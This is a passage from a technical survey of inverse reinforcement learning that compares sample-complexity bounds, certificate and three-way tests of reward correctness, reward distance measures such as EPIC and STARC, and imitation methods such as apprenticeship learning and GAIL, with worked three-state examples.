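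The 2021 paper gives the learner a simulator that, for any state and action, returns a next state and the expert's choice of action. It compares rewards by the optimal action values they produce in a second, known environment. Its guarantee covers one reward from each set, fixed in advance, so it does not bound the distance between the sets for all rewards at once.

Lindner and colleagues study learning without a simulator. Their learner starts every episode in the same state and has to travel to whatever it wants to observe. In their example, an agent can take four paths to different objects, including a treasure. A human may prefer the treasure but recommend another path because the treasure is hard to reach, so the agent cannot interpret the advice until it has explored. Their algorithm, AceIRL, tracks how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step, and chooses exploration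 policies that should reduce this uncertainty most.

Lindner and colleagues judge the estimated set of rewards by matching its members with correct rewards. An estimated reward matches a correct one if a policy that is optimal for the estimated reward in the estimated environment has a return within ε of the best possible under the correct reward in the true environment. Every reward in either set must have a match in the other.

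This criterion barely tests the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities. The zero reward is correct and gives every policy the same return, so any estimated reward can be matched with it at zero error. A learner that knows the expert's policy can also choose an estimated reward that makes this policy the only optimal one in the estimated environment. Planning then reproduces the expert's policy, which is optimal for every correct reward. Such a learner can therefore achieve zero error even if its transition probabilities are entirely wrong. Zhao and colleagues identify the same weakness using pairs of problems whose distance is 0 under the metric of Lindner and colleagues but 1 under their own.

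The 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues goes back to the simulator and measures the largest difference between two rewards in any state, action and step. It proves a lower bound for this distance. For n ≥ 9 states, k ≥ 2 actions, H ≥ 12 steps and δ ≤ 1/32, any algorithm that brings the sets within ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an expected number of samples of at least

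(1/1024) × (H³nk/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + n/5).

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³/1024 becomes H²/512. The proof combines two families of problems. In the first, one action is slightly more likely than the rest to reach a particular state. The learner must find that action with high confidence, which produces the log(1/δ) term. In the second, each alternative action raises the probability of half the next states and lowers the probability of the other half. The number of these patterns grows exponentially with n, and distinguishing them produces the n/5 term.

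If every state, action and step is sampled equally often, the number of samples needed matches this bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The constants are large. With ten states, five actions, twelve steps, transition probabilities that are the same at every step, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 5,200 samples and the upper bound is about 735 million.

Zhao and colleagues pair the two rewards that the same V and A give under the true and the estimated transition probabilities, and they require every pair to be close. They measure closeness by the difference in a policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits, so unreachable states don't count. The Hausdorff distance instead compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set, so it is never larger than the largest distance within a pair.

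Their algorithm then subtracts an allowance for estimation error, which is larger where data are scarce, so with high probability no estimated reward r̂ exceeds its correct counterpart r. The best return under r̂ is then at most the best return under r, which the expert achieves. If the expert's returns under r and r̂ also differ by at most ε, the best return under r̂ is at most ε above the expert's return under r̂. The expert's gap from the start is therefore at most ε, which again guarantees near-optimality but not Bellman's condition.

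In offline learning, where the episodes have already been collected, the amount of data required depends on a coverage coefficient C, which compares how often the policy under evaluation visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. In online learning, where the learner directs its own exploration, the number of actions replaces C and the guarantee holds for all policies. But the online theorem applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(nk)⁻⁶. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, that limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, so 1/ε² alone is above 10³⁸.

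In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that no amount of data can identify the feasible set if some state-action pairs never appear. This holds even though they require the expert to be optimal only from the start, as in the duality-gap condition. They therefore estimate an inner set of rewards that are correct whatever the unseen actions do, and an outer set of rewards that are correct for at least one possible effect of those actions.

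On the two-state motorway, a learner that sees only the expert's trips never sees a lane change on a clear road. As far as it knows, changing lanes there might always lead to a clear road or always to a lorry. Among rewards that depend only on the state, the inner set then contains only constants and the outer set contains every reward, so the learner can't tell whether the expert likes lorries, however many trips it sees. If rewards can also depend on the action, the inner set contains more than constants, because a large enough penalty for unseen actions puts a reward in it.

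The table below shows how much data suffices, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Rewards have absolute value at most 1 in every row except the last, where the distance is divided by the size of the larger reward. The 2021 row uses the same discount factor in both environments.

| Work | What must be within ε | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | best action values in a known environment, for rewards fixed in advance | simulator | γ²nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) transitions |
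| Lindner and colleagues | return of the planned policy from the start | episodes that the learner directs | H⁵nk/ε² transitions |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | the reward in every state, action and step | simulator | H³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε² transitions |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | values averaged over the states one policy visits | fixed episodes | H⁴n²C/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | the same, for every policy | episodes that the learner directs | H⁴n²k/ε² episodes |
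| Lazzati and colleagues | scaled reward differences, averaged over the data and added over steps | two fixed sets of episodes | H³Zn/ε² episodes, where Z ≤ nkH counts the combinations of state, action and step that the data can cover |

The last row omits a term for the time it takes to see the rarest of those combinations at least once.

The units differ, but some can be converted. An episode has H transitions, and an error of ε in every reward can add up to an error of order Hε in the total. To get the total within ε, the 2023 simulator method needs about H⁵n²k/ε² transitions for a fixed δ, which is also the online rate of Zhao and colleagues. Lindner and colleagues' rate lacks one factor of n, which Zhao and colleagues restore when they require the result to hold for every V and A at once. At full coverage, the offline rate of Lazzati and colleagues is also of order H⁵n²k/ε². The guarantees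 still differ, because a method with a simulator can control the error in states that an exploring learner almost never reaches.

Covering every reward adds a factor of n to the 2021 rate. If one treats 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps H, the 2021 rate is of order H⁴nk/ε², while the converted 2023 rate for unchanging transition probabilities is H⁴n²k/ε². For one fixed V, the accuracy of an average of V over the next states does not depend on the number of states, but to cover every V at once, the learner must control the total error in the row of transition probabilities, which can be of order √(n/m) after m trials.

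These rates don't guarantee that a reward is correct, so they don't involve the margin β and can't be compared with the sample sizes in the half-margin theorem.

### Large state spaces

With a million states and ten actions, n²k is 10¹³. By the lower bound, no algorithm can avoid this growth in general, even with a simulator. *Reward Compatibility* therefore assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which each state-action pair has a short list of d known features, and the transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of these features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same assumption makes the amount of data needed depend on d instead of n.

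Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that the data needed to learn the feasible set still grow with the number of states, even when features reduce the reward to d unknown weights. Bellman's condition places inequalities on those weights in every state, and these depend on which action the expert takes there, so the inequalities from one unobserved state can exclude a large part of the set.

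Their replacement, called compatibility, takes a given reward and estimates how far the expert falls short of the best return under it. The next section uses this graded score as a test. The learner can estimate the expert's return by averaging over the expert's episodes, and a state that the expert rarely visits hardly affects that average.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A user who wants to plan still needs a single reward. They can take any member of the set and hope it resembles the true reward, or look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, which is usually hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimise the average loss instead. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward.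 The best policy on average is therefore the best policy for the centroid, the mean of the set.

The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no mean until it is limited. Allowing only rewards between −1 and 1 and weighting them equally favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour. In the three-state example, random state rewards similarly made the expert's policy optimal in nearly a third of draws, although it is one of eight policies with a single action per state. Lazzati and Metelli limit V and A instead. Turning V and A into a reward scales volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the limit on V to cancel this factor. Every policy with a single action per state then has the same volume of rewards.

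The centroid follows almost at once. V ranges symmetrically around zero, so its average is zero and the shaping term disappears, along with the transition probabilities. A has the same average for every action the expert does not take. What remains is a constant penalty for departing from the expert, and after shifting and rescaling, the reward is

- 1 for the expert's action in a state it visits;
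- 0 for any other action in such a state;
- 1/k for every action in a state it never visits, since any of the k actions might have been the expert's there.

In visited states, the centroid rewards matching the expert, so the expert's policy is optimal from the starting state in any environment. It may not be optimal in unvisited states. Suppose the motorway driver's policy on the hard shoulder, an unvisited state, is to stay there forever. With two actions and γ = 0.9, staying earns ½ per step, or 5 in total, while rejoining the road earns ½ + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the centroid fails Bellman's condition on the shoulder.

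Estimating this reward requires no transition data beyond the expert's trajectories. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to each state it reaches is enough to recover the centroid exactly. If a trajectory visits each of these n states with probability at least p, then log(n/δ)/p trajectories suffice with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 152 trajectories. If the expert chooses partly at random in a known way, the centroid depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, so the learner needs more data to estimate those probabilities.

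Averaging the rewards preserves what the expert did but discards possible reasons for it. In one simulation, the expert had moved right for a few steps in a grid world and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli plan with the centroid after reversing the arrow actions, so that the action that used to move the agent right now moves it left. With the resulting policy, the agent still tries to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states the expert visited.

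## How is a recovered reward checked?

A user with a single reward from any method still has to check whether it is correct. In a simulation this is easy, because the experimenter knows the true transition probabilities and can evaluate Bellman's condition exactly. With only data, the user has to consider every environment that could plausibly have produced them, and sometimes the data are not enough to determine whether the reward is correct.

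### With the true transition probabilities

The exact test computes F_ai · R for every state i and every action a other than the expert's, and looks at the signs.

1. Solve V = R + γP_a1 V for the expert's values V.
2. For every state i and action a, compute P_a(i)V, the expected value of the next state.
3. Subtract this from P_a1(i)V. The difference is F_ai · R, and the reward is correct if no difference is negative.

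Solving the equations takes on the order of n³ operations for n states, and the comparisons take about kn² for k actions. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is about a billion operations plus ten million, which is little work for a laptop. For larger problems, one can approximate V by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with R + γP_a1 V. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 132 passes reduce it to less than a millionth of its initial size. If every entry of V is then within e of its exact value, a difference in step 3 can be off by up to 2e, so its sign is certain only if the difference is more than 2e from zero. Rounding can also turn an exact tie into a tiny negative number, so in practice the test needs a small tolerance.

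If the reward also depends on the action, step 1 uses the rewards for the expert's actions, and step 3 compares r(i,a) + γP_a(i)V between actions.

Constant rewards such as (4, 4, 4) also pass this test, so a checker should also look at the smallest difference. If it is positive, the reward is strictly correct. Some problems have no strictly correct reward, for example because two actions do the same thing. In those problems, the checker can still require at least one positive difference. This also rejects degenerate rewards that potential shaping has disguised.

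Another common check is to compute an optimal policy for the recovered reward and compare it with the expert's. This takes more computation, since the sign test evaluates one policy and planning usually evaluates several. It can also give the wrong answer when actions tie. Many planners break ties by taking the first tied action. If the expert always takes a1, the first action on the list, such a planner returns the expert's policy for the zero reward, which then seems to explain the expert perfectly. A planner that takes the last tied action returns a different policy for a correct reward under which a1 ties with another action, so that reward seems wrong. The two methods always agree when the reward is strictly correct.

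### Experiments that used the sign test

Komanduru and Honorio used the sign test to compare their program with older methods. They generated thirty random problems with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each, all with γ = 0.1, and kept only problems with a positive margin. According to the supplement to their preprint, each action in the main experiments led to a few states with high probability and to the others with low probability. Every method received the same estimated transition probabilities, and a trial counted as a success if the returned reward had no negative F · R under the true ones.

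With five states, the only competitor was Ng and Russell's program. With seven states there were three more:

- multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy that does well whatever the reward's weights are;
- Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it on the expert's behaviour;
- Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a flexible reward function and assumes that the expert chooses partly at random.

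Komanduru and Honorio report that their program reached 100% success shortly after the number of samples passed the sample complexity marked on their plots, while the other methods did much worse. According to the caption, the mark comes from the full theorem (1.41 billion samples for seven states), but according to the text, it comes from the short formula (about 19 million). The theorem's constants are much larger than necessary, so the program should succeed with far fewer samples than the full theorem requires. Since it reached 100% only after the mark, the plots suggest that the mark was calculated without those constants.

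Thirty trials is also a small sample. Even if all thirty succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The preprint adds twenty problems with ten states, for which the same limit is 14%.

In 2021, Komanduru and Honorio repeated the comparison to test their lower bound on the number of samples. All the methods succeeded in fewer than half the trials near or below the bound. A second experiment, with five states and a margin of 0.0056, gave the same result for their own program and Ng and Russell's. The bound is about 370 samples for the larger problem and 115 for the smaller, which is between four and eight observations for each pair of state and action. The results are weak evidence that the bound is accurate, because with so few samples it would be hard for any method to find a reward that passes a test with a margin this narrow.

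The problems are also tiny and random, and the low discount factor almost removes the errors that accumulate from step to step. The sign test favours Komanduru and Honorio's program, which maximises the smallest estimated score, while some of the other methods have different aims. Komanduru and Honorio point out that Gaussian process methods may not make the expert's policy optimal even with the true transition probabilities.

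Ng and Russell's program is designed to find a correct reward. Its poor results are likely because it maximises the total of the scores, which can leave ties in some states. In an invented environment with three states, the expert's action again leads to each state with probability 1/3. In states 1 and 3, a2 leads to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. In state 2, it leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. With Rmax = 1 and no penalty, the program returns (1, 0, −1), which is correct but has a tie in state 2.

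Suppose the learner has to estimate the row for a2 in state 2. If state 3 comes up more often than state 1 in its trials, the program lowers the reward of state 2 until the actions tie under the estimates. Under the true transitions, the expert's action is then slightly worse than a2. States 1 and 3 are equally likely, so this happens in nearly half of all samples, whatever their size. The environment has a margin of 0.13, so Komanduru and Honorio's program succeeds once there is enough data. A large enough penalty λ would also prevent the failure here by keeping the reward of state 2 at zero. Komanduru and Honorio do not state which λ they used, so it is unclear how much a better choice would have narrowed the gap.

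These failures can be very small. Suppose 1,000 trials produce state 1 440 times, state 2 100 times and state 3 460 times. The program returns the reward (1, −0.086, −1), whose true score in state 2 is −0.02. This reward fails the sign test, just as a reward that made the expert's action worse in every state would.

### A certificate computed from the data

A learner outside a simulation does not know the true F, but it can sometimes prove that its reward is correct. The last step of the half-margin proof showed that

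F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁,

where R̂ is the solution of Komanduru and Honorio's program and ε is the largest error in any entry of the estimated comparison vectors. So R̂ is correct if its size ‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1/ε, and strictly correct if it is smaller. Komanduru and Honorio ask for a size much smaller than 1/ε, but the inequality does not require this.

The learner can compute ‖R̂‖₁ directly and bound ε from the number of samples m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

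ε = 2 √((4/(αm)) log(4nk/δ)) × ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

The formula contains α, the smallest chance of reaching any state from the start in one step, and d, the largest number of non-zero probabilities in any row, so the learner needs bounds on both. The learner cannot know the true margin β, but the formula does not require it.

In the three-state example, ten misleading trials led the program to return the reward (0, 0, −6), whose size ‖R̂‖₁ is 6. The largest error was 0.1, so every true score is at least 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4. The half-margin theorem did not cover this case, but the certificate does, because it only requires the error to be below the estimated problem's margin, 1/‖R̂‖₁, rather than half of it. The certificate also succeeds whenever the theorem's condition holds, since an error of at most β/2 leaves an estimated margin of at least β/2.

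The same inequality can test a reward from any other method, as long as all the reward's estimated scores are positive. One rescales the reward so that its smallest estimated score is 1. The wrong reward (1, 0, 0) had a smallest estimated score of 0.033, so it becomes (30, 0, 0), and the inequality guarantees only that its true scores are at least 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2. Its true score in state 2 is exactly −2. R̂ is the smallest reward whose estimated scores are all at least 1, so if R̂ fails the certificate, every other reward fails too.

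We knew here that the error was 0.1, but a learner with ten trials could not know this. If it knows every row except the one for a2 in state 2, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 0.86, at 95% confidence. Certifying a reward of size 6 requires an error of at most 1/6, which takes 266 trials.

When the learner must estimate every row, the certificate needs much more data. In the seven-state experiments, a problem with a margin of 0.0032 requires a reward of size about 310. With 19 million samples per action and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.014, which certifies rewards only up to size 72. Certifying the required reward takes about 350 million samples. Failing the certificate is therefore weak evidence against a reward, but passing it is strong evidence in the reward's favor if the samples came from the true environment.

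### Correct, wrong or undecided

The certificate replaces all the errors with one worst-case number. A sharper check evaluates the candidate reward in every environment consistent with the data. Lazzati and colleagues do this with their inner and outer sets, in an algorithm called PIRLO. For each state, action and step in the data, they allow every row of probabilities whose total difference from the estimated row is below a limit that shrinks with more observations. For actions that never appear in the data, they allow any row. With high probability, the true environment is among those allowed.

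As before, they count a reward as correct if the expert's policy is optimal from the start. Any candidate reward then gets one of three answers:

- it is correct in all these environments (the inner set), and so surely correct;
- it is correct in none of them (outside the outer set), and so surely wrong;
- it is correct in some but not all, and the data do not decide.

"Surely" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such answer is right.

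Testing membership exactly is hard in general, because a single environment has to determine the values of both actions in each comparison. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the two values separately. A reward is surely correct if, in every state the expert visits, the lowest possible value of the expert's action is at least the highest possible value of any alternative. It is surely wrong if, in some such state, the highest possible value of the expert's action is below the lowest possible value of an alternative, assuming the agent behaves as well as possible in states the expert never visits. Using different environments for the two values can turn a firm answer into "undecided", but it cannot produce a false answer. For tasks of H steps, the check takes on the order of Hn²k log n operations.

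We can apply the same idea to the three-state example. The learner's estimate for a2 in state 2 is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and it knows the other rows. Suppose it is confident that the total error in this row is at most 0.3. (The actual total is 0.2.) Any single probability can then be off by 0.15, and so can the score in state 2 for each of these rewards:

| Reward | Estimated F · R in state 2 | Possible range | Answer |
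|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1) | 0.167 | 0.017 to 0.317 | surely correct |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.133 | −0.017 to 0.283 | undecided |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.033 | −0.117 to 0.183 | undecided |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.167 | −0.317 to −0.017 | surely wrong |

The plug-in test accepted the incorrect reward (1, 0, 0). The three-answer test is inconclusive for both that reward and the correct reward, (0, 1, 0).

Lazzati and colleagues tried the check on recordings of ten people driving in a highway simulator. Each recording has 400 steps, with three actions: turn left, turn right and continue forward. They reduced 25 measurements of the traffic to five simple features, such as whether the lane on the left is free, which gave 80 states. To estimate the transitions they pooled the data of all ten drivers, and then they tested three hand-written rewards against each driver:

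| Reward | Surely correct | Undecided | Surely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive for the driver's own actions | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| negative for a blocked right lane, a car ahead or a lane change | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| the opposite of the previous reward | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The check usefully rejected the absurd reward for every driver, but it confirmed only the reward for copying the driver, which doesn't explain why people drive as they do. Even that result depended on how the data were prepared. Lazzati and colleagues report that the copying reward would not have been in the inner sets if they had kept some observations that are improbable under their theory. Merging many traffic situations into 80 states also made the drivers seem to act partly at random, whereas the method assumes one action per state.

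The check can confirm only a limited set of rewards if the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Every surely correct reward is then at least as high for the expert's action as for any other action, in every state the expert visits. Suppose a motorway driver finds changing lane tiring but does it when behind a lorry because a clear road is worth the effort. The reward that describes this driver is lower for changing lane than for staying put. Data from the driver's own trips can never confirm this reward, because they don't exclude the possibility that staying behind the lorry might also lead to a clear road. Observing what happens to other drivers who stay put solves the problem. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the transition probabilities of an alternative action, and they differ from those of the expert's action, then some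 surely correct reward is higher for the alternative.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

None of these tests distinguishes a narrow failure from a complete one. The size of the failure is measured by the suboptimality gap, which is how much less value the expert's policy achieves than the best policy under the candidate reward. A reward is correct exactly when this gap is zero from every state.

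The sign test gives an upper limit on the gap. Suppose that the lowest score F_ai · R is −η. Departing from the expert's policy for one step then gains at most γη. The total gain of any other policy is the discounted sum of its gains at each departure, so it is at most

γη + γ²η + γ³η + … = γη/(1 − γ).

For the wrong reward (1, 0, 0), η is 0.067, and with γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.6. This is tighter than the earlier limit of 1.8, which came from the distance to a correct reward, but still well above the actual losses of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15. The new limit exceeds the losses because it counts a gain from departing at every step, whereas in this environment the agent gains only in state 2. Starting from state 2, the best policy makes about 3.3 discounted visits to that state, out of 10 in total. Each visit gains 0.06, so the loss from state 2 is 0.20. For the reward (1, −0.086, −1), which Ng and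 Russell's program returned after 1,000 trials, η is 0.02 and the limit is 0.18.

The expert's gap of 0.15 in state 1 is better judged against the range between the best and worst policies' values than against the expert's own value. From state 1, policies earn between 3.13 and 4.15 under this reward, so the expert loses 15% of the range. From state 2 it loses 21%. These percentages stay the same when one adds a constant to the reward or multiplies it by a positive number. The gap is also 4% of the expert's value of 4 in state 1, but adding 100 to every state's reward shrinks that percentage, because it raises the value to 1,004 and leaves the gap unchanged. Using the range also helps detect a constant reward, which would look perfect by the gap alone because the gap is zero. The range is zero too, so the percentage is undefined.

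The compatibility score that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli introduced for large state spaces is the expert's optimality gap measured from the initial state. A user accepts every reward whose gap is below a chosen threshold. The test tolerates small violations, and it can be reliable on limited data because an error in the estimated gap changes the result only for rewards near the threshold. But the expert's action can still be suboptimal under an accepted reward, especially in rarely visited states. The threshold must also match the scale of the reward, since halving a reward halves its gap.

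### Comparing rewards with each other

In a simulation, the experimenter often knows the reward the expert was optimising and can measure how far the recovered reward is from it. Lazzati and colleagues take the largest difference between the two rewards at each step, add these up, and divide by the larger of the two rewards' maximum absolute values. They show that if an agent plans with the recovered reward, its loss under the true reward, divided by the same maximum, is at most twice this distance, so a small distance guarantees good performance. A large distance does not necessarily mean poor performance, since the rewards (0, 1, 0) and (100, 101, 100) express the same preferences despite being far apart.

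Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance between reward functions called EPIC. It first adjusts both rewards to remove the effect of potential shaping, then measures how strongly they correlate over a chosen set of transitions. Rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

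EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it cannot be used to determine whether the expert's policy is optimal under a recovered reward. Suppose the true reward in the three-state example is (0, 0, −1). If every next state is weighted equally, the true reward has a correlation of 0.5 with both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both rewards therefore have an EPIC distance of 0.5 from the true one, although (0, 1, 0) is strictly correct and (1, 0, 0) is wrong.

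*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of reward distances that use the transition probabilities. Each distance is computed by removing every part of the two rewards that does not affect how they rank policies, rescaling what is left, and measuring the difference. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

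Correctness depends only on which policies are optimal, not on how the reward ranks the rest. In the three-state example, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both make the expert's policy the only optimal one, but they rank the other policies differently. Consider two policies that start from state 1, one taking a2 only in state 2 and the other taking it only in states 1 and 3. Under (0, 1, 0), the first policy is worse, because each use of a2 lowers the return seven times as much in state 2 as elsewhere. Under (0, 0, −1), each use of a2 lowers the return equally in every state, so the second policy is worse because it takes a2 more often. A STARC distance between these two rewards is therefore positive, although both pass the sign test.

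*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the sign test. It studies how to design a short exam that shows whether a machine's behaviour fits a person's values. In the exact version, a machine that optimises its own reward passes if every policy that is optimal for that reward is also optimal for the person's. If the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the person's reward, this is the same as requiring the machine's reward to be strictly correct.

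The two tests give different results when the person is indifferent between actions. In the earlier boundary environment, a person with the reward (1, 1, 0) does not care which action the agent takes in states 1 and 2. A machine with the reward (1, 1.1, 0) takes a2 in state 1, which suits the person equally well, so the machine passes the examination. Its reward fails the sign test because the expert took a1 in that state. The zero reward passes the sign test, unless the checker also requires a positive difference, but it fails the examination because it makes every policy optimal, including one that stays in state 3 forever.

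## Does a correct reward reproduce the expert's policy?

Under a correct reward, the expert's policy is optimal, but other policies may be too. A planner, the program that computes a policy from a reward, returns only one optimal policy, which may not be the expert's. Conversely, a learner can copy the expert's actions, or obtain as much reward as the expert, without finding a correct reward.

### From the reward to the policy

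In the three-state example, the reward (7, 2, 0) is correct, but a1 and a2 tie in state 2. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing a2 returns a policy that is optimal for this reward but differs from the expert's. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) write that a reward without a unique optimal policy can be useless to someone who wants to replicate the expert's policy and not just reach a similar value. If the expert's true reward was (0, 1, 0), the planner's policy also achieves 17% less value than the expert's from every starting state.

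A strictly correct reward has only one optimal policy, so a perfect planner returns the expert's policy. Real planners approximate action values, and if each value may be off by up to e, a planner is certain to choose the expert's action only where that action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2e.

The planner may also have to use estimated transitions. If no entry of the comparison vectors is off by more than ε, estimation lowers each score F_ai · R by at most ε‖R‖₁. With both kinds of error, the planner still returns the expert's policy if, for every state i and every alternative a,

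F_ai · R > ε‖R‖₁ + 2e/γ.

Two strictly correct rewards of the same size can differ greatly in how much of this protection they give. In the table, γ is 0.9. For the last two rows, the planner makes no numerical errors and is given the true transition probabilities for every state and action except a2 in state 1, whose probabilities it estimates from trials.

| | Reward (0, 1, 0) | Reward (0, 0, −1) |
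|---|---|---|
| Smallest advantage of the expert's action | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Errors in action values must stay below | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Chance of leaving the expert's policy, 10 trials | 35% | 17% |
| Chance of leaving the expert's policy, 100 trials | 22% | below 0.1% |

Komanduru and Honorio's program favours rewards of the second kind. Suppose the estimation error is at most a third of the problem's margin β, so that every true score is at least one half. Then a planner given the true transitions returns the expert's policy as long as its action values are off by less than γ/4.

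If the planner uses the same estimates that produced the reward, it returns the expert's policy whether or not the reward is correct. For example, after ten misleading trials, the wrong reward (1, 0, 0) passed the estimated test strictly, so planning with those estimates returns exactly the expert's policy. Reproducing the expert's policy in the learner's own model therefore does not show that the reward is correct.

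Many planners stop when their policy's value is close enough to the best value, but such a policy can still often choose different actions from the expert. A policy's loss is the discounted sum of the advantages it gives up, so the discounted number of departures from the expert is at most the loss divided by the smallest advantage. Under the reward (0, 1, 0), a policy that takes a2 in states 1 and 3 loses 7% of the value from state 1 but departs from the expert on 72% of its discounted steps. A planner with a 10% tolerance could return this policy.

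### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from the demonstrations, so it produces no reward to test. Ho and Ermon (2016) say in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because its errors compound. A small mistake can take the agent to a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where further mistakes are likely.

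According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), if the clone's action probabilities are within a total variation distance ε of the expert's, its loss over H steps is at most of order H²ε. The H² arises because the clone can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and each mistake can lower the reward for up to H steps. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and one mistake per thousand actions, the loss can be on the order of 10 out of a possible 100.

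### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng try to match the expert's return instead, using an algorithm that plans with a series of guessed rewards. Suppose we run it on the three-state example, with the agent starting in state 1 and a single feature that indicates whether the agent is in state 1. Every reward under consideration then has the form (w, 0, 0), with w between −1 and 1.

1. The learner works out from the demonstrations that the expert makes 4 discounted visits to state 1.
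2. It picks a first policy at random, say the one that takes a2 in states 1 and 3. This policy makes 3.13 visits.
3. It looks for the weight under which the expert beats this policy by the most. The answer is w = 1, with a margin of 0.87, so the guessed reward is (1, 0, 0).
4. It computes the best policy for that reward, which takes a2 in state 2 only and makes 4.15 visits.
5. It looks for a weight under which the expert beats both policies. None exists, since a positive weight favours the second policy over the expert and a negative one favours the first. The margin is zero and the algorithm stops.
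6. It mixes the two policies so that the average number of visits is 4. At the start of each run, the agent draws the second policy with probability 0.85 or the first with probability 0.15, and keeps to it throughout.

The mixture has the same expected return as the expert's policy under every reward (w, 0, 0). But neither of its two policies is the expert's, and the only reward the algorithm used for planning is incorrect. No better reward was available, since (1, 0, 0) fails Bellman's condition in state 2 and (−1, 0, 0) fails it in the other two states.

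The algorithm stops when, for every weight vector of length at most 1, some policy on its list earns within ε of the expert. The expert's feature vector is then within ε of that of some mixture of the listed policies. If it were further away, the unit vector pointing from the nearest mixture to the expert would be a weight vector under which the expert earned over ε more than every listed policy. By the bound in the first section, the nearest mixture earns within ε of the expert for any weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown true one. This mixture can be built from at most k + 1 of the listed policies, where k is the number of features.

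Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives a variant of its algorithm that replaces the search for the widest margin with a simple geometric projection. On grids of 128 by 128 cells, the variant converged slightly faster than the original.

The argument does not assume that any guessed reward is correct, which is why Abbeel and Ng explicitly do not claim to recover the true reward. If the algorithm planned with a strictly correct reward, the best policy would be the expert's, and the algorithm would stop with an exact match. So if it finishes without the expert's policy on its list, none of the rewards it planned with was strictly correct.

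The guarantee also depends on how well the features can express the true reward. If the true reward in the example is (0, 1, 0), which the single feature cannot express, the mixture earns 2.52 while the expert earns 3. Abbeel and Ng bound the extra loss by a term on the order of the largest error in expressing the true reward through the features, so the bound is weak when that error is large. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to trying to encode the expert's behaviour as a reward from the allowed class. If no reward in the class explains the behaviour well, planning with one cannot recover that behaviour.

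### Rewards left over from adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon remove the restriction and allow any cost, or negative reward, on states and actions. They look for the cost under which the expert does best compared with all other policies, when those policies also earn a bonus for acting randomly. They prove that planning with this cost and the same bonus gives a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. In their proof, the costs are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two occupancy measures are equal. Two policies with the same occupancy measure choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they reach, so planning with the unrestricted cost reproduces the expert's action probabilities in those states.

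The proof holds only if the expert takes every action at least occasionally. With a finite cost, the bonus makes the planner give every action some probability, so the planner can approximate but never exactly match an expert that always takes the same action in a given state.

Their practical method, GAIL, trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the learner changes its policy to fool the discriminator, whose output serves as its reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the goal as minimising

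D_JS(learner's occupancy, expert's occupancy) − λ × (randomness of the learner's policy),

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. No reward appears in this formula.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward because, once the learner matches the expert, an optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Such a reward is correct by Bellman's condition, but like (4, 4, 4), it makes every policy optimal. Training, however, fixes the output at 0.5 only for state-action pairs that occur in the data. The network may output anything for an action that neither the expert nor the final learner takes. Bellman's condition compares the expert's action with those actions, so the reward may not even be correct.

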